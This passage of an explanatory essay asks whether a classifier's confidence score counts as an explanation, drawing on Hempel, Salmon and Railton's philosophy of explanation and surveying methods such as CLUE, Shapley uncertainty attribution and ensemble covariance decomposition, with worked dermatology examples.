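The reason for the second step is that high aleatoric uncertainty usually means the classes overlap, so a similar case with a different label should be close by. Feature attributions are less suitable there because a small change to the input can alter them greatly. When both uncertainties are low, the classes are well separated and the attributions should be more stable.

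Zhu and colleagues tested these expectations on ten tabular datasets, using three ways of estimating uncertainty. When uncertainty was estimated from each case's nearest neighbours, higher aleatoric uncertainty was associated with closer counterfactuals on all ten datasets, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.89. With an ensemble estimate, the correlations were generally weaker, and on two datasets they had the opposite sign.

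For feature attributions, they measured how much Shapley values changed when the input changed slightly. With the nearest-neighbour estimate, higher aleatoric uncertainty went with less stable attributions on seven of the ten datasets. After they removed the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty, this was true of nine. On a wine dataset, the correlation rose from −0.31 to 0.52.

These results are fairly good evidence that uncertainty can help a designer choose between explanations, but they don't show that uncertainty is an explanation. Zhu and colleagues support that claim with an argument and two illustrations. The first uses the test case with the highest epistemic uncertainty in a dataset about types of glass. Its attribution ranked barium content and refractive index highest, but a plot of the two showed that the case was far from the training data. The second uses images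 of handwritten digits, where the most uncertain case produced a counterfactual that made no sense. Both illustrations support withholding a poor explanation, but neither tests whether "the model lacks training" is a good one.

A confidence report has a serious weakness as an explanation of the prediction itself. A classifier might label one mole malignant and another benign, both with high epistemic uncertainty because the training data contains no moles of their kind. A dermatologist would get the same explanation for opposite results, so it can't explain why they differ. It does explain why she should trust neither result, and it may help her decide what to do next.

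This makes the argument the strongest of the three, but it applies to few confidence reports. In the earlier example of the ten networks, the same 70% can be entirely aleatoric or entirely epistemic, so only a system that also reports the division could show the dermatologist that training is the problem. Even then, an epistemic score alone doesn't show which of Zhu and colleagues' two causes applies. For example, more pictures of moles would not help if the photograph shows a coffee stain.

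Zhu and colleagues don't consistently equate uncertainty with explanation either. They describe it as complementary to classical explainability methods and warn that end users may find degrees of uncertainty hard to interpret. They credit Thuy and Benoit with already using decomposed uncertainty as an explanation. But they call that study limited because it covers only neural networks and two families of uncertainty methods, and leaves out other explanation techniques.

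### How the 2026 survey treats confidence reports

The survey by Löfström and colleagues gives conflicting evidence on whether a confidence report is an explanation. They identify three roles for uncertainty in explainable AI. It can be an explanatory signal that conveys confidence or risk alongside a prediction, it can qualify or constrain an explanation, and it can help people assess how robust an explanation is. They list the explanatory signal first and describe Thuy and Benoit as framing uncertainty estimation as "an explainability mechanism".

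Their rule for choosing papers is much stricter. In borderline cases, they included a paper only if it integrated quantified uncertainty into the explanation process, "rather than merely reporting predictive uncertainty". They excluded papers that reported uncertainty only in terms of performance or calibration, without any effect on the explanation or its interpretation. They rejected five of the papers they read in full because those papers had no explanation component. Thuy and Benoit's article is not among the 46 papers they selected. Löfström and colleagues don't say whether they excluded it under this rule or their database search missed it.

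The survey's examples of uncertainty as an explanatory signal partly account for the conflict. The survey cites four papers, each of which shares at least one author with it. One of the methods in these papers, Calibrated Explanations, presents prediction intervals alongside the importance of each feature. Its uncertainty is part of an explanation that also contains reasons, unlike the output of a classifier that returns only "malignant, 70%".

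A method meets the survey's formal definition if it distinguishes sources of uncertainty, such as aleatoric and epistemic, and communicates them in a way people can understand. A report of "70%" would not be enough by itself, but "70%, mainly because the networks disagree" could qualify without naming any feature of the mole.

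## The case that a confidence report is not an explanation

The main objection to calling a confidence report an explanation is that it doesn't show why the model made its prediction. A dermatologist who reads "malignant, 70%" can learn how much to trust the label, but not why the classifier chose it. Philosophers of science drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to AI, and also worked out when a probability does explain something.

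### Two kinds of why-question

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel distinguishes explanation-seeking questions from reason-seeking ones. An explanation-seeking question takes a fact for granted and asks why it is so, such as why the planets move in elliptical orbits. A reason-seeking question, which he also calls epistemic, asks for grounds to believe a statement that is still in doubt. If a forecaster says a hurricane will veer into the Atlantic and a listener asks why, the listener wants evidence, because the hurricane hasn't veered yet.

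The dermatologist can ask both reason-seeking and explanation-seeking questions. She doesn't yet know whether the mole is malignant, so "Why should I believe it is?" is reason-seeking, and a calibrated 70% answers it. She can already see that the classifier returned "malignant", so asking why it did is explanation-seeking, and the 70% doesn't answer that question.

*Explainability and uncertainty*, a position paper on AI in healthcare (Salvi, Seoni and colleagues, 2025), reports that Stanford researchers found an algorithm more likely to classify skin lesions as malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. Rulers were more common in its training images of malignant lesions. If the doctors at a clinic also tend to put rulers beside suspicious moles, such a classifier's scores could even be calibrated there. The dermatologist would see the same 70% score whether it came from the mole's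 border or from the ruler.

Hempel thought that an adequate explanation of an event must show that the event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability, so it also gives grounds for believing that the event happened. But grounds for belief need not explain anything. Measurements can give excellent evidence that the Earth's magnetic field varies over the day without indicating the cause. In Hempel's view, such evidence lacks a law or general principle that connects the fact with its circumstances. A classifier's record of being right on 70% of similar cases is evidence of this sort.

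Many classifiers return the category with the highest probability. With two categories, this rule and a 70% score for "malignant" guarantee the label, so a defender of confidence reports might argue that the score explains it. If the rule can stand in for a law, the argument has the form that Hempel called deductive-nomological, in which laws and particular facts together logically imply the event. But any score above 50% would have produced the same label, so the difference between 70% and 95%, which is the useful part of a confidence report, adds nothing to this explanation. The dermatologist would also still want to know why "malignant" scored higher than "benign".

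### When a probability explains an event

A more serious objection is that scientists often explain events with probabilities. Hempel accepted this and built a model for such cases, which he called inductive-statistical explanation. His example is a patient, John Jones, who recovers from a severe streptococcus infection. The explanation has two premises:

1. The probability of recovery from such an infection after treatment with penicillin is close to 1.
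2. Jones had such an infection and received penicillin.

Together they make it practically certain, though not logically certain, that Jones recovered.

This explanation involves two different probabilities. The first premise states a statistical probability, which is how often a treatment leads to an outcome over many cases. The practical certainty of the conclusion is an inductive probability, which measures how strongly the premises support it. Hempel insisted that an inductive probability makes no sense apart from its premises, because the same statement can be likely on some evidence and unlikely on other evidence.

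A confidence report is like the probability in an inductive argument, given without the premises that support it. If Jones's sister asked why he recovered and his doctor answered "95%", she would not learn why he recovered. To explain the recovery, the doctor would have to say that Jones was given penicillin and what penicillin generally does.

Hempel also found that statistical explanations, unlike deductive ones, can use true premises to support opposite outcomes. If Jones had a penicillin-resistant strain of streptococcus, or were in his eighties with a weak heart, true premises would make it practically certain that he would *not* recover. Someone could therefore produce an apparently sound explanation whether he recovered or not.

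Hempel's remedy was the requirement of maximal specificity. An explanation must use the probability for the narrowest class to which current knowledge assigns the case, unless a broader class has the same probability. Hempel (1968) later revised the wording in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness* to fix a technical defect.

A calibrated confidence report can easily fail this requirement. Suppose a classifier reports 70% confidence in "malignant" for 100 lesions, and glare from the flash spoils 20 of the photographs:

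| Lesions reported at 70% | Number | Malignant | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| With glare | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Without glare | 80 | 62 | 77.5% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% |

The classifier is calibrated at this level, but a dermatologist who notices glare on her photograph should use 40%. To get that figure, she has to recognize that the glare matters. She then has a fact about the case as well as a number, and that fact is the beginning of an explanation.

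### Relevant factors and mechanisms

The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected in *Statistical Explanation* (1971) that even a high probability in the right class may explain nothing. He imagines someone crediting vitamin C for Jones's quick recovery from a cold because nearly everyone who takes it recovers within seven days. The premises are true and the probability is high, but colds clear up just as quickly without vitamin C. In another of his examples, a man is said to have avoided pregnancy by regularly taking his wife's birth control pills, but he could not have become pregnant anyway.

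Salmon concluded that explanations depend on statistical relevance, meaning that the facts they cite must change the probability of the event. If 95% of colds clear up within a week with or without vitamin C, the vitamin is irrelevant to recovery, even though the probability of recovery is high.

For a classifier, the equivalent is the difference that each feature makes to the output. In the earlier example with two features, the mole's border alone raised the probability of "malignant" from 20% to 50%, while its colour alone raised it only to 30%. Nobody could recover either change from the final 70%. Feature attribution comes much closer to what Salmon wanted, although it measures relevance to the model's output and he was concerned with events in the world. These two kinds of relevance can differ, since a ruler can strongly affect the output but can't make a mole malignant.

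Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, argues that a probability can be tiny and still belong to a good explanation. His example is a nucleus of uranium-238 that emits an alpha particle. These nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that a particular one decays in a particular year is about one in 6.5 billion. Hempel's model can't explain such an improbable event. Railton's explanation has four steps:

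1. Nuclear theory describes how an alpha particle can escape from a nucleus by chance.
2. A law follows from the theory. Over a period of length *t*, every uranium-238 nucleus that outside radiation doesn't disturb has a probability of 1 − e^(−λ*t*) of emitting an alpha particle, where λ is a constant for this kind of nucleus.
3. This nucleus was undisturbed uranium-238, so it had that probability.
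4. It did in fact decay.

Railton calls the last step a parenthetic addendum because the first three don't guarantee it. The mechanism and the law explain the event, and they would explain it equally well if it were likely. Railton illustrates this with a random wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. A stop on black can be explained as well as a stop on red. Someone told only that the chance of black was 1% would have no explanation of either result.

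Railton restricts his account to truly random processes. He notes that about 99% of cases of infectious mononucleosis involve swollen lymph glands, but that some undiscovered condition might determine which patients are the exceptions. If so, the 99% figure would only record how often swelling occurs, and it could not explain why any particular patient's glands swelled.

A confidence report differs from a probability that explains an event mainly because it estimates how likely a label is to be correct, not how likely the classifier was to return it. An ordinary trained classifier returns the same label every time it is given the same photograph and settings. If it labeled a photograph "malignant" with 70% confidence, the probability that it would return that label was therefore 100%.

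Some AI systems choose their outputs partly at random. A language model, for example, typically picks each word at random according to weights, which help explain why it wrote one word and not another. But the probability that the model writes a sentence is different from the probability that the sentence is true.

Philosophers disagree about whether the size of a probability matters to an explanation. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a history of the debate, Salmon describes D. H. Mellor's view that circumstances explain an event better the more probable they make it. Salmon rejects this view, partly because he thinks the measure it needs would rest on an arbitrary choice. But even on Mellor's view, the explanation has to include the circumstances, and a confidence report leaves them out.

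### What people accept as an explanation

Hempel studied the logic of explanation, not whether people find explanations helpful. According to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), accounts like his hold that words such as "comprehensible" do not apply to scientific explanation. A confidence report could fail all the philosophers' tests and still satisfy users of AI systems.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt that a confidence report is an explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other, and one of his four main findings is "Probabilities probably don't matter". He means that people find causes more effective than probabilities in an explanation, and that a statistic doesn't satisfy them unless it comes with a cause. A student who asks why she got only 50% on an exam won't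 be content to hear that most students scored around 50%. Learning why most of them did would help, but learning why she did would help more.

Statistics can still explain some things. Miller borrows an example from Josephson and Josephson about a bag that contains only red balls. "All the balls in the bag are red" is a good answer to "Why did we draw a red ball?" but a poor answer to "Why is this ball red?" A better answer to the second question is that someone painted it. Similarly, a classifier's accuracy can explain why about 70 of 100 biopsies on moles with a certain score come back positive, but not why the classifier labelled one of those moles malignant.

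Miller's finding that statistics are unsatisfying has less support than its prominence suggests, because it rests mainly on examples like these. The experiments he discusses alongside them test whether people prefer explanations that are likely to be true, which is a separate question. In one series, Lombrozo described a patient whose symptoms could come from a single disease or from several at once. Participants tended to choose the single disease even when the combination was more probable. This shows that people don't always pick the most likely explanation, but not that they dislike probabilities in explanations.

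Miller's definitions also favour his conclusion. He defines explainable AI as revealing the underlying causes of a decision, which excludes a bare confidence report from the start, just as the broad definition used by Liao and colleagues included it.

In one of Miller's own illustrations, an imagined conversation, a user asks a program that classifies insects and spiders how it knows that spiders have eight legs. The program gives a statistical answer, that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". This is a good answer because "How do you know?" is, in Hempel's terms, a reason-seeking question.

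Psychologists have since given statistics a somewhat larger role in explanation. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, though not a direct reply to Miller, notes that researchers have studied how people judge causes far more than how they judge explanations. It gives reasons to expect that both mechanisms and statistical associations affect how people judge explanations. For instance, people are more likely to infer an explanation when probabilistic evidence supports it more strongly. This weakens Miller's claim but does little to show that a confidence report is an explanation, because the associations are between a cause and its effect.

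It is also unclear whether AI systems should give people the explanations they prefer. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) cites Koehler's finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true, and raises the question of whether systems should exploit such weaknesses or protect people from them. A convincing account of the ragged border might make the dermatologist too sure that the mole is malignant, and a calibrated 70% could temper her confidence. That would justify showing her the number without making it an explanation.

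### Confidence as a complement to explanation

Some researchers accept that confidence reports aren't explanations and want systems to provide both. Some experiments also make this distinction. In one fact-checking study, the "no explanation" group saw only the system's verdict and how certain it was.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that explaining a model's behaviour may not be enough for people to judge whether the model is wrong or lacks the information it needs for the task. Uncertainty estimates can help people judge this, but only if they are calibrated, because otherwise they misinform people.

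They accept that uncertainty can help explain an automated decision after the fact, as their medical example shows. Suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and that a model gives a patient a 2% probability of cancer. The expected loss from reporting "healthy" is 0.02 × 100 = 2, while the expected loss from reporting "cancer" is 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. A system that minimises expected loss will therefore report cancer, even though the patient very probably doesn't have it. The patient can't make sense of that report without knowing both the 2% and how the two errors are weighted. The probability is part of the explanation for reporting cancer, because the system used it to decide, but it doesn't explain how the model arrived at 2%.

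Salvi and colleagues call explanation and uncertainty quantification "two sides of the same coin". They observe that most methods for quantifying uncertainty don't explain where it comes from, which makes the results hard for clinicians to evaluate. But they are not entirely consistent about the categories, because in one passage they call the probability score that accompanies a label "a simple XAI method" (XAI means explainable AI), while warning that it can mislead if the model isn't calibrated.

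They support their case for combining the two with a small demonstration. They trained a network to sort brain scans into four classes, three of them types of tumour, and tested it on 394 images. For each image they produced a heat map of the areas that most influenced the result. They then ran the network 20 more times with dropout sampling and compared the new heat maps with the original. The average correlation between the maps was 0.76 when the network was right and 0.54 when it was wrong. In some cases the network was highly confident in a wrong answer, and the instability of the heat map gave a better warning of the error.

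Their demonstration shows that explanations and confidence scores can carry different information about the same case. But it measured the uncertainty of an explanation, so it doesn't show that a confidence report explains anything. Salvi and colleagues add that a stable heat map doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either, because a network can consistently find the right area and misinterpret it.

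### Whether the dispute is only about words

Part of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Hempel did not claim that his models cover every use of "explain", and he thought it irrelevant to object that they don't fit cases like explaining the rules of a contest or how to bake a Sachertorte. *Explanation from Specification* (2020), which considers theories of explanation for AI, quotes a summary by Cross and Roelofsen in which "why" can ask for causes, a justification, a purpose or several other things. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of research on interpretable machine learning, likewise separates "why" from "why-should" questions. Anyone who counts a justification as an explanation can also count a calibrated confidence report of 70% as one.

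The choice of definition has practical effects once someone has a duty to explain. Suppose a hospital's contract requires a skin-lesion classifier to provide "an explanation for every result". One supplier's classifier reports "malignant, 70%". Another's reports "malignant" with a heat map of the photograph but no confidence score. Under a definition as broad as NIST's, the first supplier has complied, even though the dermatologist may never find out that the classifier is responding to rulers in the photographs. If the contract accepts only reasons for the output, the second supplier has complied, but the dermatologist can't tell which results most need a second look.

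The hospital could avoid the problem by dropping the word "explanation" and asking for both the reasons for each label and a calibrated estimate of how likely the label is to be right. Each would need a different test. Biopsy results can show whether the confidence scores are calibrated. To check the heat maps, the hospital would have to alter the photographs, for example by covering the highlighted areas, and see whether the classifier's output changes. If doctors at a clinic photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, a classifier that relies on rulers could pass the biopsy test, but covering the ruler would reveal that reliance.

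## The third position: explaining why the model is unsure, and how it is done

A hospital that asks for the reasons behind each label and a calibrated confidence report may still not learn why one mole scored 70% and another 95%. Supporters of the third position think this difference needs explaining. They can agree that "70%" explains nothing by itself, but they hold that the classifier's reporting 70% can be explained, just as its choice of "malignant" can. In Hempel's terms, "Why was the classifier only 70% confident?" is an explanation-seeking question.

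Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, borrow a distinction from research on human decision-making. The issue of an uncertainty is what someone is unsure about, and its source is what makes them unsure. For the dermatologist, the issue is whether the mole is malignant. A confidence report measures the uncertainty about that issue but does not identify its source. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, call the study of sources "explainable uncertainty quantification" and describe uncertainty attribution as its main approach.

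Anyone who accepts feature attribution as a way to explain predictions will find this position hard to reject. A classifier computes its entropy from the photograph just as it computes the probability of "malignant", so a method that explains one number can usually explain the other. But if an attribution method explains the prediction unfaithfully, there is little reason to trust its explanation of the uncertainty.

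An explanation of a model's uncertainty can differ greatly from an explanation of its predictions. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that is less certain about some age groups even though its training data covers all ages equally. An explanation of its predictions would not reveal this. *Getting a CLUE* recommends explaining the prediction when the network is confident and the uncertainty when it is not. Its reason is that an unsure network's prediction may depend heavily on chance aspects of training, such as the random initial values of its weights, and an explanation of that prediction will reflect them too.

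### A classifier with two features

An invented classifier makes the methods easier to compare. It responds to whether the mole in a photograph has a dark mark and whether the photograph is blurred. Half of all photographs show a mark, half are blurred, and the two features are independent.

| Photograph | Probability of "malignant" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mark, no blur | 90% | 0.469 bits |
| No mark, no blur | 10% | 0.469 bits |
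| Mark, blurred | 50% | 1.000 bits |
| No mark, blurred | 50% | 1.000 bits |

The dermatologist has a blurred photograph of a mole with a mark. The classifier gives it 50%, which is as uncertain as a prediction with two possible answers can be. The blur causes the uncertainty, since a clear photograph of the same mole would score 90%, so a good explanation of the uncertainty should name the blur and not the mark.

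### Changing the photograph until the classifier is surer

One way to find the source of an uncertainty is to look for a small change that would remove most of it. Counterfactual CLUE, the method that *Getting a CLUE* introduced, does this with the help of a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks trained on the same kind of pictures as the classifier. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder turns a code back into a picture. The search has five steps:

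1. Encode the original photograph.
2. Decode the current code into a new photograph and compute the classifier's uncertainty about it.
3. Add a penalty for how far the new photograph is from the original.
4. Adjust the code slightly in the direction that lowers this total, then return to step 2. The search takes at most 35 rounds and stops sooner if the total has almost stopped falling.
5. Decode the final code and show the user what has changed.

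The quantity to minimise is therefore

uncertainty of the new photograph + λ × its distance from the original,

where λ sets how much a change costs. For the blurred photograph of the marked mole, suppose that removing the mark costs 0.2 and removing the blur costs 0.3. Leaving the photograph alone gives a total of 1.000. Removing only the mark gives 1.000 + 0.2 = 1.200, removing only the blur gives 0.469 + 0.3 = 0.769, and removing both gives 0.469 + 0.5 = 0.969. The best choice is to remove the blur, which is the right answer.

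The result depends on λ. If removing the blur added a penalty of more than 0.531, the best choice would be to change nothing. *Getting a CLUE* sets λ separately for each dataset so that the two terms are of similar size. The paper's stated aim is to find the smallest change that would make the model certain, but the formula only balances certainty against closeness, and in this example 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain.

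The autoencoder keeps the changes realistic. A search that could alter each pixel freely might make the classifier sure by adding noise that means nothing to a person. *Getting a CLUE* compares this to telling someone that they would have got a loan if their age had been −10. In one illustration, a direct search on an ambiguous handwritten digit produces noise, while a search through the autoencoder's codes redraws the lower part so that the digit looks normal.

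The display leaves out or plays down minor changes. In tabular data, it highlights a continuous feature only if its value has moved by at least 15 percentile points within the training data. In images, it multiplies each pixel's change by the size of that change, so a pixel that changed five times as much as another looks 25 times as prominent. This suppresses the small errors the autoencoder makes with any image, but it could also hide a faint, widespread change.

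There are often several ways to change a photograph so that the model becomes certain about it. In the main experiments, the search does not favour either label, so an ambiguous mole might turn into a clearly malignant one or a clearly benign one, and each would point to different features. *Getting a CLUE* repeats the search from slightly different starting codes to find these alternatives. A follow-up, *δ-CLUE* (2021), instead looks for a varied set of answers within a fixed distance, δ, of the original code. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a version that summarises the changes across many inputs, so that a developer can audit a model without reading explanations one at a time.

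Other researchers look for changes without an autoencoder. Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary (2024), in *Ensured*, describe uncertainty as "an additional dimension to explain" and search for new feature values that would reduce epistemic uncertainty. They measure it with an interval. A calibration procedure adds the case to a set of labelled examples twice, once as malignant and once as benign, and computes a probability each time. These two probabilities are the ends of the interval, and the single figure for the user is

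high ÷ (1 − low + high).

Intervals of 65% to 80% and 69% to 71% both give 70% to the nearest whole number. The dermatologist would see the same confidence report for both, although the first estimate is much less certain. An "ensured explanation" identifies a feature value that would narrow the interval. She can't always act on it, because some features, such as a patient's age, can't be changed. But learning that the interval would be narrower if the patient were ten years older might still show her that the classifier has more information about older patients.

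### Dividing the uncertainty among the features

Uncertainty attribution, by contrast, leaves the input as it is. The simplest version measures how steeply the uncertainty rises or falls when a feature changes slightly. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) averages the size of these slopes over many test cases, separately for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. But a slope describes only very small changes. *Getting a CLUE* argues that uncertainty rarely changes in a straight line and that following the slope can lead to unrealistic inputs.

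Shapley values don't rely on slopes. Watson and colleagues define several versions for uncertainty. The most direct, applied earlier to a mole's border and colour, averages out any missing feature before computing the entropy. The four possibilities for the blurred photograph of the marked mole are as follows.

| Features available | Probability of "malignant" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 1.000 bits |
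| Mark only | 70% | 0.881 bits |
| Blur only | 50% | 1.000 bits |
| Both | 50% | 1.000 bits |

The 70% is the average of 90% and 50%, because a photograph of a marked mole is equally likely to be clear or blurred. The features can arrive in two orders:

- If the blur comes first, it changes nothing, and the mark then changes nothing either.
- If the mark comes first, it lowers the entropy by 0.119 bits, and the blur then raises it by the same amount.

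On average, blur gets +0.06 bits and mark gets −0.06. The signs make sense, since a mark usually helps the classifier decide and blur removes that help. But the scores are tiny and add up to zero, even though the classifier is as uncertain as it can be about this photograph.

The arithmetic is correct. Shapley values divide up the difference between the final entropy and a baseline, which here is the entropy with neither feature available. With no information about the photograph, the classifier would give 50%, an entropy of 1 bit. It also gives 50% for a blurred photograph, so the difference is zero and the Shapley values sum to zero. Because they explain only the change from the baseline, not the total uncertainty, a user who doesn't know the baseline can easily misread them.

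Watson and colleagues use a different version in their experiments. They compute the entropy of each complete prediction and then average, rather than averaging the probabilities first and then computing the entropy. Half of all photographs have an entropy of 0.469 bits and half have 1 bit, so the baseline is 0.734. Learning about the mark doesn't change this average, but learning about the blur raises it to 1 bit, whether that happens before or after learning about the mark. The blur therefore gets +0.27 bits and the mark gets zero.

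A third method compares the photograph with a specific picture. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) uses an autoencoder to find a similar, realistic picture that the classifier places in the same category with almost no uncertainty. The method gradually transforms that picture into the original photograph and adds up how much each pixel changes the entropy along the way. Because the starting picture has an entropy close to zero, the scores account for nearly all of the uncertainty. The invented classifier's entropy never gets that low, so the nearest equivalent is to start from a clear photograph of the same marked mole, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

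| Why is the classifier more uncertain than it would be … | Baseline | Mark | Blur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with no information about the photograph? | 1.000 bits | −0.06 | +0.06 | 0 |
| about photographs on average? | 0.734 bits | 0 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| about a clear photograph of this mole? | 0.469 bits | 0 | +0.53 | +0.53 |

All three rows are correct for the same classifier and photograph. The dermatologist probably has the last question in mind, since she can take a clear photograph. A developer who wants to know why some photographs cause more trouble than others would do better with the second question. A score of "+0.06" without a baseline could mislead either of them.

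With real data, the scores can be easy to interpret. When Watson and colleagues applied their method to a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, it highlighted the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained", which contains both criticism and praise. For a network that distinguishes handwritten threes from eights, the odd angle and small lower loop of one 8 raised the epistemic uncertainty. Perez and colleagues show a photograph that a classifier could not confidently label as a dog or a cat, where the scores highlighted a leash and a human hand. However, they computed those scores with a simpler technique that generally performed poorly in their tests.

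Watson and colleagues also used the scores to find inputs that had changed since training. They added a little random noise to one feature of the test cases in each of four datasets and compared the attributions before and after. The altered feature stood out with large positive or negative scores. A clinic that has replaced its camera could use this method to find which property of the new pictures is raising the classifier's uncertainty.

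The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 40 features, there are more than 500 billion combinations to compare. Shapley values give the most weight to very small and very large combinations, so just over 0.1% of the combinations carry half of the total weight. Programs therefore compute only a sample, which introduces some error.

### Finding what an ensemble disagrees about

Explaining why an ensemble is unsure means finding what makes its members disagree. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) measure uncertainty as the variance of the members' predictions and trace it to features and pairs of features. They apply an ordinary feature attribution method to each member separately, then compute how the resulting scores vary and covary across the ensemble. Under certain conditions, these variances and covariances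 add up exactly to the variance of the predictions.

Suppose two networks estimate a lesion's thickness in millimetres from its border and colour. The table shows three lesions, and each pair of numbers gives the millimetres a network attributes to border and then to colour.

| Lesion | Network 1 | Network 2 | Estimates | Border alone | Colour alone | Joint effect | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
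| A | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3, 2 | 1, 0 | 5 and 1 | 1 | 1 | +2 | 4 |
| C | 3, 0 | 1, 2 | 3 and 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

For lesion A, both networks add a millimetre for colour, so colour affects the estimate but not the uncertainty. For lesion B, the network that gives more weight to the border also gives more to the colour, so the two differences add up. For lesion C, the networks differ on both features, but the differences cancel out and the estimates are identical.

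A complete explanation has a score for every pair of features, which is too much to show for a photograph with thousands of pixels. Bley and colleagues offer two summaries: one keeps only the scores for single features, and the other splits each joint effect equally between its two features. They get better test results with the first, but for lesion C it would give border and colour a score of 1 each, even though the ensemble has no uncertainty to explain. The second would correctly give both zero.

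Bley and colleagues demonstrate the method with networks that classify photographs of celebrities as male or female. They removed every picture with eyeglasses from the training data, trained an ensemble of five networks, and retrained a copy with the missing pictures restored. Before retraining, the method attributed much of the uncertainty about people with glasses to the glasses. Afterwards, that share fell sharply and overall accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2%. An experiment with hats gave similar results. They had picked the 100 pictures whose uncertainty fell most after retraining, which favoured the method. Still, the experiment shows how a developer could use an explanation of uncertainty to decide what data to collect.

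In a second demonstration, an ensemble of ten networks forecast German electricity prices. During a storm in February 2020, the method attributed much of the uncertainty to high renewable production and low demand, especially the combination of the two around midnight. Bley and colleagues inferred that the important quantity was the difference between demand and renewable production, and confirmed that uncertainty tended to be higher when this difference was small. They suggest this is because, when wind power nearly covers demand, owners of fossil-fuel plants may sell at a loss to avoid the cost of reducing output, and prices become erratic.

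They treat the ensemble's disagreement as a measure of how volatile prices are, which is open to question. Iversen and colleagues point out that the covariance method can't explain aleatoric uncertainty. Ten networks could all forecast the same average price for a day on which prices swing wildly. Disagreement among networks reflects differences in what they learned from the data, which may or may not match the market's volatility.

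### Finding what makes the data noisy

Iversen and colleagues explain aleatoric uncertainty more directly. They start with a network that predicts a number, such as a lesion's thickness, and add a second output for the variance, which is how widely the true values scatter around the prediction. Then they apply an existing attribution method to the variance output instead of the prediction.

The network needs a reason to give an honest variance, because the training data contains only the true thickness of each lesion and not how uncertain it was. The reason comes from the quantity that training minimises. For each case it is

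log(variance) + (error)² ÷ variance.

The first term penalises a variance that is too large, and the second penalises one that is too small for the errors that occur. Suppose the squared error for a certain kind of lesion averages 4. With natural logarithms, a variance of 1 gives an average penalty of 0 + 4 = 4, a variance of 16 gives 2.77 + 0.25 = 3.02, and a variance of 4 gives 1.39 + 1 = 2.39. The average penalty is lowest when the network's variance equals the average squared error.

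Training on this formula from the start can be unstable, so Iversen and colleagues first train the network to predict well and then switch to the full formula. This also lets a developer add a variance output to an existing network without retraining it from scratch, which matters if the original training took a lot of computation.

To check what the method highlights, they built pictures in which the source of the uncertainty is known. Each contains a white digit and a grey digit. The correct answer is a random number from a bell curve centred on the white digit, with the grey digit as its standard deviation. With a white 7 and a grey 2, the answer will usually be between 5 and 9. An explanation of the prediction should highlight the white 7, and an explanation of the uncertainty should highlight the grey 2. Most of the attribution methods they tried focused on the grey digit, but one spread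 its scores about equally over both, so the choice of attribution method matters even when the network is the same.

Engineers have begun to use the idea for sensors. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) studies a network that corrects gyroscope readings and reports a variance for each of three axes. The paper scores how much each input signal contributes to the correction and to the variance at each moment, then compares normal conditions with disturbed ones. The scores for a single reading were noisy, so the study relies on averages over many readings. These averages can show which sensor usually makes the network unsure, but they are less useful for explaining a single doubtful correction.

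### Guaranteeing a minimum confidence

The methods so far estimate how much each feature matters. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) uses logic to prove which feature values are enough to guarantee a given level of confidence. It builds on abductive explanations, which list feature values that guarantee a model's answer whatever values the other features take. Dropping any value from the list would break the guarantee.

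An ordinary abductive explanation guarantees only the model's answer, not its level of confidence. Chagas and colleagues imagine a model that identifies two flowers as the species *Iris setosa*, the first with 98% confidence and the second with 51%. Both have petals 1.4 centimetres long and 0.2 wide, and those two values are enough to guarantee the answer "setosa". The same explanation therefore applies to both identifications, despite the difference in confidence.

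Their solution is to compute the lowest confidence that any flower matching the explanation could receive. They do this for boosted trees, which are collections of small decision trees whose outputs add up to a score. Their example has two trees, and the more negative the score, the more confident the model is that the flower is a setosa. If the petal width is 1.9, the second tree always gives −2, while the first gives −3 or −1, depending on the petal length. The total is therefore −5 or −3, for a confidence of 99.33% or 95.26%. A petal width of 1.9 alone thus guarantees the answer "setosa" with at least 95.26% confidence.

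A user can also ask for a stronger guarantee. The procedure starts with all of a flower's feature values and tries removing them one at a time. After each removal, a solver finds the lowest confidence that the remaining values allow. If that confidence is still high enough, the value stays out. Otherwise it is put back. Suppose a flower with a petal width of 1.9 has a total score of −5 and the user wants 99% confidence. Petal width is no longer enough, because a flower with the same petal width but a different petal length could score only −3, which is too low for 99% confidence. The explanation therefore has to include both measurements.

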